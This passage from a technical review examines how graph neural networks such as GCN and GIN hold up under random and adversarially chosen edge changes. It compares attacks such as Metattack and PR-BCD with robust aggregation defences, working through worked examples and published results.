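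The second part of the test needs no new training. The tester takes the GIN with the sum and divides each surviving sum by $1-p$. This restores the expected size without giving the network any information about which nodes lost edges or how many. Multiplying by the old degree over the new one would also restore the size, but it would give the network back the old degrees, and someone who favours the injectivity explanation could fairly object to that. At $p = 1$ there is no sum left to rescale, so the tester can instead multiply each node's own vector by the average number of terms in an intact sum, which is about five on Cora with the node itself included. Size was the problem if accuracy rises from 43% towards 60% or beyond, but not if accuracy stays the same.

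A few details could spoil the result:

- Batch normalisation at test time uses averages stored during training, and deletion makes those averages wrong. Layer normalisation works from each node's current vector and avoids this.
- Sum and mean agree on nodes with one neighbour, so the results should be split by degree. Citeseer's average degree is only 2.7.
- Accuracy can hide a large change inside the network. It's worth recording how far the node vectors move too, a quantity whose expected value Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*.

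Another way to study this question is to keep every edge and train and test on nodes of different degrees. *A Comprehensive Graph Pooling Benchmark*, a 2024 comparison of pooling methods, splits Cora this way, with an average of 5.9 neighbours for training nodes and 1.3 for test nodes. Deleting 78% of the edges would reduce the average degree by the same proportion. The benchmark doesn't compare aggregators, but its split would suit such a comparison. One drawback, which random deletion avoids, is that papers with few citations may differ from well-connected ones in other ways, such as their age or subject.

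If size turns out to be the cause, the remedy is not always to stop using sums. Schneckenreiter and colleagues' square-root rule looks like a simple compromise. Over nine graph classification tasks, GIN averaged 71.2% with it, 69.3% with a sum and 51.7% with a mean. But in some data the neighbour count helps determine the right answer. *GemNet*, a 2021 network for molecules, lost accuracy whenever its designers rescaled sums by the number of neighbours, probably because the interactions between atoms add up. In such data, a smaller sum after a deletion is correct for the graph the network was given, and the error comes from the missing edge.

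### The most robust network may be the least accurate

GIN isn't always the worst choice, even though it looks bad everywhere when judged by relative drop. The table gives Rao and colleagues' results on Amazon Photo with half of the edges deleted. The last column shows how much of its lead over the MLP each network lost.

| Network | Intact | Half deleted | Relative drop | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
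| MLP | 88.5% | 88.5% | 0% | – |
| APPNP | 92.2% | 91.7% | 0.5% | 14% |
| GCN | 89.7% | 89.1% | 0.7% | 50% |
| GraphSAGE | 93.9% | 93.0% | 1.0% | 17% |
| GIN | 92.6% | 89.6% | 3.2% | 73% |

The MLP has the smallest relative drop because it doesn't use edges, and GIN has the largest, nearly five times GCN's. On the damaged graph, GraphSAGE is the most accurate and the MLP the least. GIN is still half a point more accurate than GCN, but that lead could be chance, since their standard deviations over ten seeds are 0.8 and 0.5. For data with half of its links missing, GraphSAGE is the best choice in this table, even though three of the others have smaller relative drops.

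The share of the lead lost measures how much of the edges' benefit is gone, which a small relative drop in score can make hard to see. However, this share is unstable when the lead is small. GCN's lead was only 1.2 points, so an error of 0.3 points in either score would considerably change the 50% figure for its lost share.

Relative drops are also hard to compare between graphs. Pubmed has three classes, so a network that guesses at random still classifies a third of the papers correctly. A GIN that starts at 77.6% and ends up guessing therefore has a relative drop of 57%. On Cora, which has seven classes, the drop to guessing would be 82%. GIN's relative drops of 30.5% on Pubmed and 44.1% on Cora are about equally bad, because each is a little over half the drop that guessing would produce. Readers can work out any of these measures from a table that gives the intact accuracy, the accuracy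 after deletion and the MLP's score.

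## Searching for the worst edge changes

Random deletion removes both helpful and misleading edges, while an attacker can remove only the helpful ones and add new misleading ones. A structural attack therefore usually does much more harm than a random change to the same number of edges. A worst-case test searches for those harmful changes.

### A node with four neighbours

Suppose a network averages a node's score with its neighbours' scores, and predicts class A if the mean is positive and class B if it is negative. The node belongs to class A and has a score of 0.2. Three of its neighbours have scores of 1, and the fourth has a score of −1. The mean is (0.2 + 3 − 1)/5 = 0.44, so the network correctly predicts class A.

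| Neighbours deleted | Mean | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | A |
| One agreeing | 0.30 | A |
| Two agreeing | 0.07 | A |
| All three agreeing | −0.40 | B |
| All four | 0.20 | A |

Deleting the edges to the three agreeing neighbours makes the prediction wrong, and deleting the fourth edge as well makes it right again. Deleting three of the four edges at random causes this error one time in four. In the other three cases, the remaining neighbour agrees and the mean rises to 0.60.

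In the example, the node gets 0.20 with no neighbours and −0.40 with only the wrong one, so removing every edge is not the worst an attacker can do. The same is true with a GCN's weights in place of a plain mean, provided that the remaining neighbour has fewer than 49 edges of its own. This contradicts a claim in *GUARD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a defence against inserted edges. It sets deletion aside partly on the grounds that even if an attacker removes all of a node's edges, a GCN is "at worst degraded" to an MLP.

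The comparison with an MLP is also too optimistic, because a graph neural network that loses its edges after training can score well below an MLP, as the GCN did on Arxiv and GIN did on three citation graphs.

### Setting the rules

The tester first has to decide which edits to permit, based on the application. Li and colleagues point out that users of a recommender system can buy new items but can't delete their purchase history. An attack on such a system should therefore only insert edges. If the worry is missing links, the attack should only delete them. Bahi makes the wider point that many attacks assume an adversary can rewrite arbitrary edges, which a real adversary may not be able to do.

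A *local* attack tries to change the prediction for one node, and a *global* attack tries to lower accuracy on the whole test set with one shared budget. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic et al.) sets global budgets of up to 15% of all edges. Its local budgets are a percentage of the target node's degree, so a 70% budget lets an attacker change seven edges around a node with ten neighbours.

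With such relative budgets, they broke nodes of degree 1 and degree 5 equally often. With a fixed number of edges, well-connected nodes are harder to break, so the choice of targets affects the result. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) warns that evaluations often include too few high-degree nodes. To avoid this, Mujkanovic and colleagues drew 20 targets from each of six degree groups, the highest covering degrees 15 to 25.

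Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker knows the weights, the data and the labels. A *gray-box* attacker knows the training labels but not the weights, so it trains a substitute network, or *surrogate*, and attacks that instead. A *black-box* attacker knows neither and can only query the model. A worst-case test should be white-box even if no real attacker would know that much, because more information generally allows a stronger attack and so a tighter bound on the true minimum.

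Finally, the tester chooses between evasion and poisoning. Poisoning is harder to test, because every candidate graph leads to a differently trained network.

A simple search works very well for local evasion attacks on small graphs, and was often stronger than more sophisticated local attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues try every edge flip that touches the target or one of its neighbours, keep the most harmful one, and repeat until the prediction changes or the budget runs out. For a paper with four neighbours in a graph of 2,485 papers, each round takes about 12,000 runs of the network. The search is far too slow for a global attack, where any pair of nodes is a candidate.

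### Nettack and Metattack

Nettack (2018) and Metattack (2019) set the pattern for later work. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes both attacks and tests Metattack.

Nettack is a local attack on a surrogate, usually a GCN without its nonlinear functions. It first rules out flips that would noticeably change how degrees are distributed in the graph. Then it scores each remaining flip by

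$$\max_{i \neq y} \ln Z_{u,i} - \ln Z_{u,y}$$

where $Z_{u,i}$ is the surrogate's probability that target $u$ belongs to class $i$, and $y$ is the true class. If the true class has probability 0.7 and the best wrong class 0.2, the score is −1.25. If a flip changes these to 0.45 and 0.5, the score becomes 0.11, and a positive score means a wrong prediction. Nettack makes the flip with the highest score and starts again. It can also change node features in the same way.

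Metattack is a global poisoning attack that treats the adjacency matrix as a setting of the training process. It trains a surrogate for a fixed number of steps, then calculates the gradient back through all of them to find how a small change to each entry would affect the trained network. Multiplying the gradient for the pair $(u,v)$ by $1 - 2A_{uv}$ gives the benefit of a flip. This factor is 1 for an absent edge and −1 for an existing one, since deleting an edge lowers its entry. Metattack makes the best flip, recalculates and repeats.

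In Jin and colleagues' tests on Cora, Metattack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.1% to 76.7% with a budget of 5% of the edges, to 65.6% with 10% and to 38.4% with 25%. Lee and colleagues' MLP, which doesn't use edges, scored 64.9% with a similar share of labels, so the attack with a 10% budget roughly cancelled the benefit of using edges.

Both attacks are greedy, so one run with a large budget also gives the result for every smaller budget. But a greedy attack never undoes a flip, even if later flips make that flip useless.

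### PR-BCD

Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (PR-BCD) can revise its selection of edges, and it works on graphs with millions of nodes. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) built it on an earlier method, projected gradient descent (PGD), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*. PGD replaces the yes-or-no decision to flip each edge with a probability of flipping it. With a flip probability of 0.3, an existing edge gets a weight of 0.7 and an absent edge gets a weight of 0.3. The network can run on this weighted graph, and the gradient gives the effect of a small change to each weight.

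The node with four neighbours shows how the gradient separates useful flips from useless ones. If the edge to neighbour $u$ has weight $w_u$, the mean is

$$m = \frac{h_v + \sum_u w_u h_u}{1 + \sum_u w_u}, \qquad \frac{\partial m}{\partial w_u} = \frac{h_u - m}{1 + \sum_u w_u}$$

On the intact graph $m = 0.44$, so the gradient is 0.11 for an agreeing neighbour and −0.29 for the disagreeing one. To lower the mean, an attacker should reduce the weight of an agreeing edge and leave the disagreeing edge alone. The formula also covers absent edges, which have a weight of zero. For an unconnected node with a score of −3, the gradient is −0.69, so adding that edge looks like the best move.

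PGD keeps a probability for every pair of nodes. On Pubmed, with 19,717 nodes, this takes about 20 GB of memory. For Products, a graph of 2.4 million items from an online shop, the full adjacency matrix alone would take 24 terabytes. PR-BCD works on a random block of pairs instead:

1. Draw $b$ random pairs of nodes and set their flip probabilities to zero.
2. Run the network on the weighted graph, compute the gradient for the pairs in the block, and move each probability in the direction that does more harm.
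3. Bring the probabilities back between 0 and 1, with a sum no larger than the budget $\Delta$. With a budget of 2 and probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.
4. Keep the pairs with probabilities above zero and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half of the block is above zero, replace the lowest half anyway.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then stop replacing pairs and refine the remaining probabilities with smaller steps.
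6. Flip each pair with its final probability to get an ordinary graph. Do this many times, discard any graph that exceeds the budget, and keep the most harmful one.

The last step is necessary because the budget holds only on average. With a budget of two flips and probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, all three pairs flip in 28% of draws, which exceeds the budget by one. The tester must also measure accuracy on the final graph rather than the weighted one, since harm that depends on fractional edges may disappear when every edge is either present or absent.

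In a large graph such as Arxiv, which has about 14 billion pairs of papers, a block of a million pairs covers only 0.007% of them. The search still works because many different sets of edges do similar harm, and it only has to find one of them. Geisler and colleagues trained a GCN on Arxiv and attacked it for 500 rounds in less than two minutes. Block size affects the strength of the attack on large graphs, but more rounds can make up for a small block.

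For a deletion-only test, the tester fills the block with existing edges. All of Cora's edges fit into one block, so step 4 is unnecessary. For poisoning, *Poisoning × Evasion* combines PR-BCD with Metattack's idea of backpropagating through training.

### A loss that does not waste the budget

Computing the gradient requires a smooth measure of harm, because accuracy changes only in jumps. Cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, is smooth but suits a global attack poorly, because an attack that maximises it will use much of its budget on papers that are already misclassified. If the model gives such a paper's true class a probability of 0.05, lowering this to 0.01 raises the cross-entropy by 1.6 but leaves accuracy unchanged. In a two-class problem, lowering the true-class probability of a correctly classified paper from 0.55 to 0.45 raises the cross-entropy by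 only 0.2 but makes the prediction wrong.

Geisler and colleagues use the *tanh margin* instead:

$$\tanh\Big(\max_{c \neq y} z_c - z_y\Big)$$

where $z_c$ is the network's score for class $c$ before softmax. This function is steep near the decision boundary and almost flat far from it, so the attack concentrates on papers whose predictions it can still change. Better losses of this kind could double the strength of an attack.

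With a budget of 10% on Cora-ML, PR-BCD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%. PGD, which uses the full matrix, lowered it to 66.2%, and a greedy version of PR-BCD lowered it to 62.2%. No single attack is always strongest, so a tester should run several and keep the lowest accuracy at each budget. On Products, changing about 2% of the edges lowered the network's accuracy below 60%, the level of an MLP.

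These figures are only upper bounds on the minimum accuracy. Certificates give lower bounds by proving that no attack within the budget can succeed. Two checks can reveal a faulty search. First, accuracy should never rise with the budget, because a graph within a 2% budget is also within a 5% budget. Second, a deletion attack should lower accuracy at least as much as the worst of a hundred random deletions of the same size.

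### Why adding edges is usually stronger

Cora has almost 700 absent pairs for every existing edge, and a bigger choice makes it more likely that some change does great harm.

The other reason is that deletion can only work with the neighbours a node already has. The mean always stays between the lowest and highest scores among the node and its remaining neighbours. If all four neighbours in the example had positive scores, no deletion could make the mean negative. About 80% of Cora's edges join papers of the same class, so many papers have few or no neighbours that could mislead the network on their own. But an added neighbour can be as dissimilar as the attacker likes. One new neighbour with a score of −3 takes the mean in the example from 0.44 to −0.13, which no single deletion can do.

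The advantage depends on finding such a neighbour. If the most extreme score available is −1, the attacker needs either three insertions or three deletions to change the prediction.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) measured the difference exactly in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*. They trained a two-layer GCN on the largest connected component of Cora, took each node in turn as the target, and tried every way of adding or deleting one of its own edges. The average node has four edges to delete and about 2,480 to add.

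| Graph | Some single insertion changes the prediction | Some single deletion changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.6% of nodes | 14.3% of nodes |
| Citeseer | 84.7% of nodes | 13.8% of nodes |

They checked every option, so these are true worst cases for a single change to the target's own edges. Allowing both insertion and deletion broke no more nodes than allowing insertion alone. Still, deleting one edge was enough to break one in seven nodes on Cora.

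A GCN's weights also make some unconnected nodes more useful to an attacker than others. The weight on an added edge falls with the new neighbour's degree, so a paper with one existing edge gets 1.8 times the weight of a paper with eight. When Li and colleagues ran three gradient-based attacks against many different targets, the attacks kept connecting the targets to the same few low-degree nodes. On Cora, 50 nodes accounted for almost 90% of the choices.

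### Which edges the attacks change

The searches mostly add edges, but the share of deletions varies a lot. Jin and colleagues counted Metattack's changes on Cora, Citeseer and Polblogs, a network of political blogs.

| Graph | Budget | Added | Deleted | Deletions as a share of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 5% | 226 | 27 | 11% |
| Cora | 25% | 981 | 287 | 23% |
| Citeseer | 5% | 181 | 2 | 1% |
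| Citeseer | 25% | 743 | 174 | 19% |
| Polblogs | 5% | 732 | 103 | 12% |
| Polblogs | 25% | 2,500 | 1,678 | 40% |

Most of the added edges joined nodes with different labels and, where the graph had features, very dissimilar features. Most of the deleted edges had joined similar nodes with the same label. Both kinds of change reduce homophily.

Deletions look rare in this table partly because there are so few edges to delete. At the 5% budget on Cora, Metattack deleted 1 in 188 existing edges and connected 1 in about 13,600 unconnected node pairs, so a given edge was about 70 times as likely to change as a given unconnected pair. Deletions become more common as the budget grows, probably because the attack uses up the best insertions first. The high share of deletions on Polblogs may be related to its lack of node features, since an added neighbour can't bring in unusual words.

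Mujkanovic and colleagues also found that their attacks mostly inserted edges, whichever model they targeted. But deletions mattered much more in local attacks, and they were especially useful against the defences GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. GNNGuard, for example, ignores edges between nodes with dissimilar vectors. This blocks many harmful insertions, but it can't restore a deleted edge. A tester who leaves out deletions because they are weak against a plain GCN may therefore overestimate the robustness of a defended one.

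### Breakdown points

Even if a mean barely changes under random deletion, one inserted edge can change it greatly. If the attacker adds a neighbour with a score of −100 to the example, the mean falls from 0.44 to −16.3, and with a score of −1,000 it would fall to −166.

Statisticians describe this weakness with the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of bad values that can move a result arbitrarily far. If a node aggregates $n$ honest values, including its own, and the attacker adds $m$, the bad share is $m/(n+m)$. A single bad value can move a sum, a mean or a GCN's weighted mean arbitrarily far, so all three have a breakdown point of $1/(n+1)$, the lowest possible. A median breaks down only when there are as many bad values as honest ones, so its breakdown point is 1/2, the highest possible.

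Chen and colleagues therefore propose replacing the GCN's weighted mean with a median, computed separately for each feature, or with a *trimmed mean*, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging. The table applies each rule to the example, including the node's own score. The trimmed mean here drops 20% of the values at each end.

| Rule | Intact | One neighbour at −100 added | Three neighbours at −1 added | Three agreeing neighbours deleted |
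|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.20 | −97.8 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Mean | 0.44 | −16.3 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.73 | 0.30 | −0.13 | −0.40 |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

The extreme neighbour changes the prediction under the sum and the mean, but not under the median or the trimmed mean. Adding three ordinary neighbours from the other class changes it under every rule, and so does deleting the three from the node's own class. A high breakdown point limits how far the result can move, but the result can still cross the decision boundary. The definition of breakdown point also covers only added values, since deleting values can't send a mean to infinity while any remain.

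### Soft versions of the median

A hard median ignores most of its input and can be awkward to train. In 2020, Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann proposed the *Soft Medoid*, a weighted average that favours the vectors closest to all the others. It needs the distance between every two neighbours, which is expensive for a node with many. The *Soft Median*, from Geisler and colleagues, needs only each neighbour's distance to the median. With $c_u$ as that distance and $k$ as the number of features, neighbour $u$ gets a weight proportional to

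$$\exp\left(-\frac{c_u}{T\sqrt{k}}\right)$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the Soft Median favours vectors near the median. As $T$ grows, the Soft Median approaches the ordinary mean, and as $T$ shrinks towards zero, only the vector nearest the median counts. With $T = 1$, the example with a neighbour at −100 gives 0.67, because that neighbour's weight is practically zero.

The tests used this rule within Soft-Median-GDC, which first uses personalized PageRank to connect each node to a wider neighborhood. After a PR-BCD attack on 10% of Cora-ML's edges, Soft-Median-GDC had an accuracy of 75.2%, against 64.5% for a GCN. A GCN with only the wider connections added reached 67.4%, so most of the gain came from the aggregation rule. On the intact graph, Soft-Median-GDC's accuracy was 82.4%, almost the same as the GCN's.

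Local attacks are harder to resist. Li and colleagues ran five attacks on Cora, each with a budget of edge changes equal to the target node's degree. A plain GCN classified 9% to 15% of the targets correctly, compared with 31% to 42% for a GCN using a median and 33% to 46% for one using a Soft Median. The median-like rules helped a lot, but the models still misclassified more than half of the targets under every attack.

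Both comparisons used attacks generated on surrogates or plain GCNs rather than on the median-based defences themselves, so the true worst-case accuracy of these defences may be lower.

### An attack has to fit the defence

A defence can look strong just because the attack wasn't designed for it. Before it trains or predicts, Jaccard-GCN removes edges between papers that share too few words. In Jin and colleagues' tests on Cora with a Metattack budget of 25%, it scored 64.6%, while the plain GCN fell to 38.4%. But Metattack had chosen edges that would harm a GCN, and most of them joined very dissimilar papers, so the filter removed many of them. An attacker who knows about the filter will add only edges that pass it.

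An *adaptive* attack takes the defence into account. Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories, picked seven well-known ones before running any experiments, and then designed adaptive attacks for each. Their first working attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to develop. The one on SVD-GCN, which simplifies the adjacency matrix to filter out unusual edges, took three days. With a budget of 2% of the edges, the SVD-GCN attack brought accuracy below 24%, far lower than that of a plain GCN.

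To compare defences across budgets, they plotted accuracy against budget and measured the area between this curve and the MLP's accuracy, up to the budget where the two meet. Beyond that budget, ignoring the graph would give better accuracy. For local attacks they used the ordinary area under the curve. Adaptive attacks reduced these areas by 40% on average compared with attacks designed for a GCN, a statistically significant reduction in 85% of cases. Almost half of the defences did worse than a plain GCN under global attack. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in some settings, but less than their designers had reported.

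The comparison was generous to the defences because Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned the defences' settings for robustness against the new attacks. They tuned the GCN as well. They also point out that researchers have worked on attacking GCNs for years, so the GCN's measured accuracy is probably closer to its true minimum than the defences' is, and the defences may be weaker than measured.

Their paper is useful as a manual too. A tester with a new defence should try the following:

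- Run the defence on graphs that already broke other models. Mujkanovic and colleagues published theirs for this purpose. Failing this test settles the matter, but passing it doesn't, because SVD-GCN would have passed part of it.
- Replace any step that blocks the gradient with a smooth substitute during the search. GNNGuard drops edges below a similarity threshold, for instance, so a dropped edge has a gradient of zero even if a different weight would do harm.
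- Put the original step back before measuring accuracy. Otherwise the test is of a different model.
- Start the search from a graph that worked against another model if it gets stuck at the beginning.
- Tune the attack as carefully as the defence. For Metattack, even the optimiser that trains the surrogate made a clear difference.

GUARD removes a target's edges to a fixed list of nodes that attackers tend to use, 200 of them on Cora. Under one of the attacks, it raised a GCN's accuracy on the targets from 13.8% to 81.7%. But that attack was designed against a surrogate model without GUARD. An adaptive attacker could connect the target to any of the more than 2,200 other nodes, or delete edges, which GUARD isn't designed to detect.

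### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest recent comparisons. It covers plain GNNs, robust GNNs and large language models (LLMs) adapted to graphs, tested on ten datasets from academic, web, social and shopping networks. In a *text-attributed graph*, every node comes with a text, such as a paper's abstract or a product description. Most earlier tests reduced these texts to word counts, but this comparison used RoBERTa, a language model that turns a text into a vector reflecting its meaning.

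The evasion attacks, PGD or the greedy version of PR-BCD, changed 20% of the edges, and the heuristic poisoning attack changed 30%. These budgets were deliberately large because, after a weak attack, the models ranked mostly by their accuracy on the intact graph, which is a poor measure of robustness.

GNNGuard, a method from 2020, was among the best under evasion. It compares neighbours' vectors, and better text vectors make that comparison more reliable. An LLM fine-tuned on each node's text and its neighbours' texts also beat most of the robust GNNs. Under poisoning, this LLM ranked lower, and APPNP and two related networks that use information from distant neighbours did best.

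Models that resisted changes to the edges tended to fail when Lei and colleagues changed the texts instead. After they replaced the texts of 40% of the test nodes, GNNGuard and the fine-tuned LLM did badly, while a plain GCN held up well. This is probably because a model that resists bad edges by relying more on a node's own text is harmed more when that text is bad. Attacks on the edges do little harm on Pubmed, where the texts are informative enough, but much more on two graphs of Amazon products, where the models depend on neighbouring nodes.

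The ranking under evasion needs some caution because the attacks came from a GCN that used word counts, so they weren't adapted to GNNGuard's filter or to the RoBERTa vectors it compares. Lei and colleagues treat adaptive attacks separately, and the main ranking mostly shows how well each model withstands an attack designed for a different model. This isn't the worst case, but it is a realistic threat, since a real attacker may have no better method available.

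The same applies to the proposed defence, SFT-auto, an LLM that checks for signs of an attack before it classifies a node. It flags possible tampering with the edges if a node's text is dissimilar to those of more than half its neighbours. An attacker who knows this rule could add four dissimilar neighbours to a node that has four similar ones without being flagged.

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* reruns several widely used gray-box attacks under one standard procedure and finds that differences in procedure can lead to inconsistent or exaggerated results. Many of the attacks also scale poorly to large graphs and are less effective against high-degree nodes. Published tests can therefore overstate how well a defence works if they use a weak attack, or how strong an attack is if they choose easy targets.

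## What a random result says about the worst case

If a network does badly in a random deletion test, it does at least as badly in the worst case, but a good result proves very little about the worst case. Suppose that deleting 5% of the edges at random lowers a network's mean accuracy from 80% to 70%. Accuracy must be 70% or lower on at least one of the damaged graphs, because an average can't be lower than every number in it. An attacker allowed to delete 5% of the edges could choose that graph.

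If $S_1, \dots, S_D$ are the sets of $\Delta$ edges that disappear in $D$ draws, then

$$\text{Acc}_{\min}(\Delta) \;\le\; \min_i \,\text{acc}(f_\theta, G \setminus S_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \text{acc}(f_\theta, G \setminus S_i)$$

The measured mean accuracy is an upper limit on the true minimum, just as the expected mean is, so the limit needs no allowance for chance. The lowest accuracy among the draws is a tighter limit, and reporting it takes no extra runs.

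The inequality still holds if the attacker has extra options, such as inserting edges. It doesn't apply if the attacker can only insert edges, or if the attacker changes the graph before training but the random test changes it afterwards. It also doesn't strictly apply if the random test deletes each edge independently, because some draws delete more edges than the attacker's budget allows.

### Why more draws rarely find the worst case

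No similar inequality works in the other direction. If one deletion set in a million makes a network fail, the chance that 1,000 draws include such a set is $1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1000}$, or about 0.1%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about three million draws.

Harmful sets of edges can be much rarer than that. The node with four neighbours in the previous section got the wrong class after losing its three agreeing neighbours. If that node were in Cora, a random deletion of ten of the 5,429 edges would include the edges to those three neighbours about once in 222 million draws. An attacker who can choose which edges to delete would need to delete only those three.

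Higher deletion rates make it easier to catch one node failing, but not many nodes failing together. Suppose 100 of Cora's 1,000 test papers have this weakness, each through a different set of three edges. An attacker can make all 100 fail by deleting 300 edges, which lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points. Deleting 543 edges at random, a tenth of the graph, makes each of these papers fail with a probability of about 0.09%. Each draw therefore causes 0.09 failures on average, and five or more papers fail together only about once in 20 million draws.

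If a prediction survives 1,000 random deletions, then random, accidental edge loss would change it less than 0.3% of the time, with 95% confidence. But 0.3% of the ways to delete ten edges from Cora is about 2 × 10²⁸, so an attacker could still have nearly that many to choose from.

### Changing only how the edges are chosen

To measure the gap between random and worst-case damage, a tester should run both tests on the same trained networks and test nodes, with the same number of changed edges and the same timing.

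The random test and the attack must also make the same kinds of change. At a 5% budget on Cora, Metattack added 226 edges and deleted 27, so a fair random baseline adds 226 edges and deletes 27 at random. Flipping 253 random pairs of papers would usually delete no edges, because so few pairs have one. The simplest comparison allows only deletions in both tests.

For each of several networks, the tester then subtracts the accuracy under attack from the mean accuracy over the random draws. The average of these differences measures the gap.

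### Random and optimised changes to the same networks

In a similar comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained ten networks of each type on Cora, fixed the weights and changed 1,000 pairs of papers, either at random or with one of two search methods. Wst-PGD searches for the changes that would move the node vectors furthest under the least favourable node features. Prob-PGD, their own method, does the same for typical features. They tested a GCN; SGC, which is a GCN without nonlinear functions between its layers; and a GIN with a single layer of weights in place of each MLP.

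| Network | Intact | Random | Wst-PGD | Prob-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, accuracy | 80.1% | 78.3% | 78.5% | 77.9% |
| GCN, shift of vectors | – | 93 | 97 | 106 |
| SGC, accuracy | 80.3% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 77.5% |
| SGC, shift of vectors | – | 136 | 151 | 160 |
| GIN, accuracy | 74.9% | 71.8% | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| GIN, shift of vectors | – | 974 | 16,901 | 43,565 |

The random flips match the two search methods in number and timing, but may not match them in the kinds of change they make. Of 1,000 random flips on Cora, only one or two delete edges and the rest add them. The two search methods can choose any mixture of deletions and additions.

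The random result badly understates the danger for GIN, which lost 3 points of accuracy under random deletion and 18 under Prob-PGD. The gap for GCN was small, but that doesn't show that its worst case is close to its average, because these searches are designed to move vectors rather than lower accuracy, and they don't use the labels. PR-BCD, which is designed to cause wrong predictions, lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML by 18 points with only 798 changes.

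The results on MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules in two classes, show that ranking networks by a random test can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues changed 5% of the edges in each test molecule, or roughly one edge. Random changes raised the GCN's accuracy from 70.0% to 73.2% and lowered the GIN's from 82.9% to 70.5%, so the GCN looked much more robust. Under the Prob-PGD attack, however, the GCN fell to 42.9% and the GIN only to 76.6%. The test set has about 38 molecules, so each one changes accuracy by 2.6 points. Small differences therefore mean little, but the GCN's 27-point fall is unlikely to be noise.

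On MUTAG, random changes harmed the GIN more than optimised ones did. The inequality still applies, so the GIN's true minimum is at most 70.5%, the result under random changes. The 76.6% under Prob-PGD is a looser upper limit. Reporting only the optimised attack would make this GIN look safer than the random test shows it to be.

### The expected-perturbation formula

Prob-PGD maximises a formula for the average squared shift of the node vectors. Let $g(S)$ be the matrix that a network uses for aggregation, and let $E = g(S) - g(S_p)$ be its change when the edges change. If $x$ holds one feature for all nodes, the output of a single linear aggregation step shifts by $Ex$, and

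$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Ex\|^2 = \sum_{u,v} K_{uv}\,(E^\top E)_{uv}, \qquad K_{uv} = \mathbb{E}[x_u x_v]$$

The matrix $K$ records how strongly the features of two nodes are related. The average is over node features, with the changed edges held fixed, not over random deletions. The formula is exact for one linear step. For a network with several layers, Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound.

With sum aggregation, the formula splits into one term for each changed edge and one for each pair of changed edges that share a node. Suppose $u$ loses its edges to $v$ and $v'$, every feature has an average square of 1, and $K_{vv'} = 0.5$. The sum at $u$ loses $x_v + x_{v'}$, which has an average square of $1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 3$. The sums at $v$ and $v'$ each lose $x_u$, which adds 2, for a total of 5. Two deleted edges with no node in common would give 4.

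If $u$ loses the edge to $v$ but gains one to the similar node $v'$, the changes partly cancel and the total is only 3. If the new neighbour is dissimilar, with $K_{vv'} = -0.5$, the total is 5 again. This helps explain why attacks commonly cut edges between similar nodes and join dissimilar ones.

### A large change is not always a harmful one

Wst-PGD moved the GIN's vectors on Cora 17 times as far as random changes did, yet accuracy was 2 points higher than after random changes. A likely reason is that Wst-PGD concentrated its changes on a few nodes. Suppose every node has the single feature 1 and the network sums over neighbours. Deleting ten edges that share no nodes changes 20 sums by 1 each, for a total squared shift of 20. If all ten edges meet at one hub, deleting them changes the hub's sum by 10 and ten other sums by 1 each, for a total squared shift of 110. This is more than five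 times as large, but it affects only 11 nodes instead of 20.

The same problem affects guarantees based on the size of the change in the adjacency matrix. *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs* derives one for GIN. For $L$ layers without biases, and with $\epsilon = 0$, it is

$$\|\Phi(S,X) - \Phi(\hat S,X)\|_F \;\le\; \delta \, L \, q^{L-1} \Lambda \, \|X\|_F$$

Here $\Phi$ is the table of final node vectors, $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, $\Lambda$ depends on the weights, and $q$ is the highest degree plus one. The size of the change, $\delta$, is the operator norm of $S - \hat S$, the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. The changed edges can alter the result at any of the $L$ layers, and each of the other layers can multiply the difference by up to $q$.

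To check whether this bound is useful, the paper compares it with a limit on the distance between the outputs for any two graphs with the same highest degree. The ratio of the bound to this limit is $\delta L / 2q$. For a two-layer GIN on Cora, where $q = 169$, randomly deleting 10% of the edges gives a ratio of 0.025. On MUTAG, where no atom has more than three neighbours, the ratio reaches 1.27 with eight layers, so the bound is looser than one that ignores which edges changed.

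Of the four kinds of edge deletion that the paper compares on Cora, PR-BCD's changed the matrix least, with $\delta = 3.77$. Deleting the same number of edges at random gave 4.23, deleting edges on many shortest paths gave 7.50, and deleting edges in the dense core gave 9.20.

Hubs probably explain most of this. If $k$ deleted edges meet at one node and touch no other deleted edges, their operator norm is $\sqrt{k}$. Cora's largest hub has 168 neighbours and loses about 17 of them in a random deletion of 10%, and $\sqrt{17}$ is 4.12, close to the full 4.23. The hub still has 151 neighbours, so its prediction is unlikely to change. Removing three of an ordinary paper's four neighbours can easily change its prediction, but the operator norm of that deletion is only 1.73. A small norm isn't a sign of an attack either, since on MUTAG, which has no hubs, PR-BCD gives a larger norm than random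 deletion, 1.41 against 1.27.

### Attacks that follow a rule of thumb

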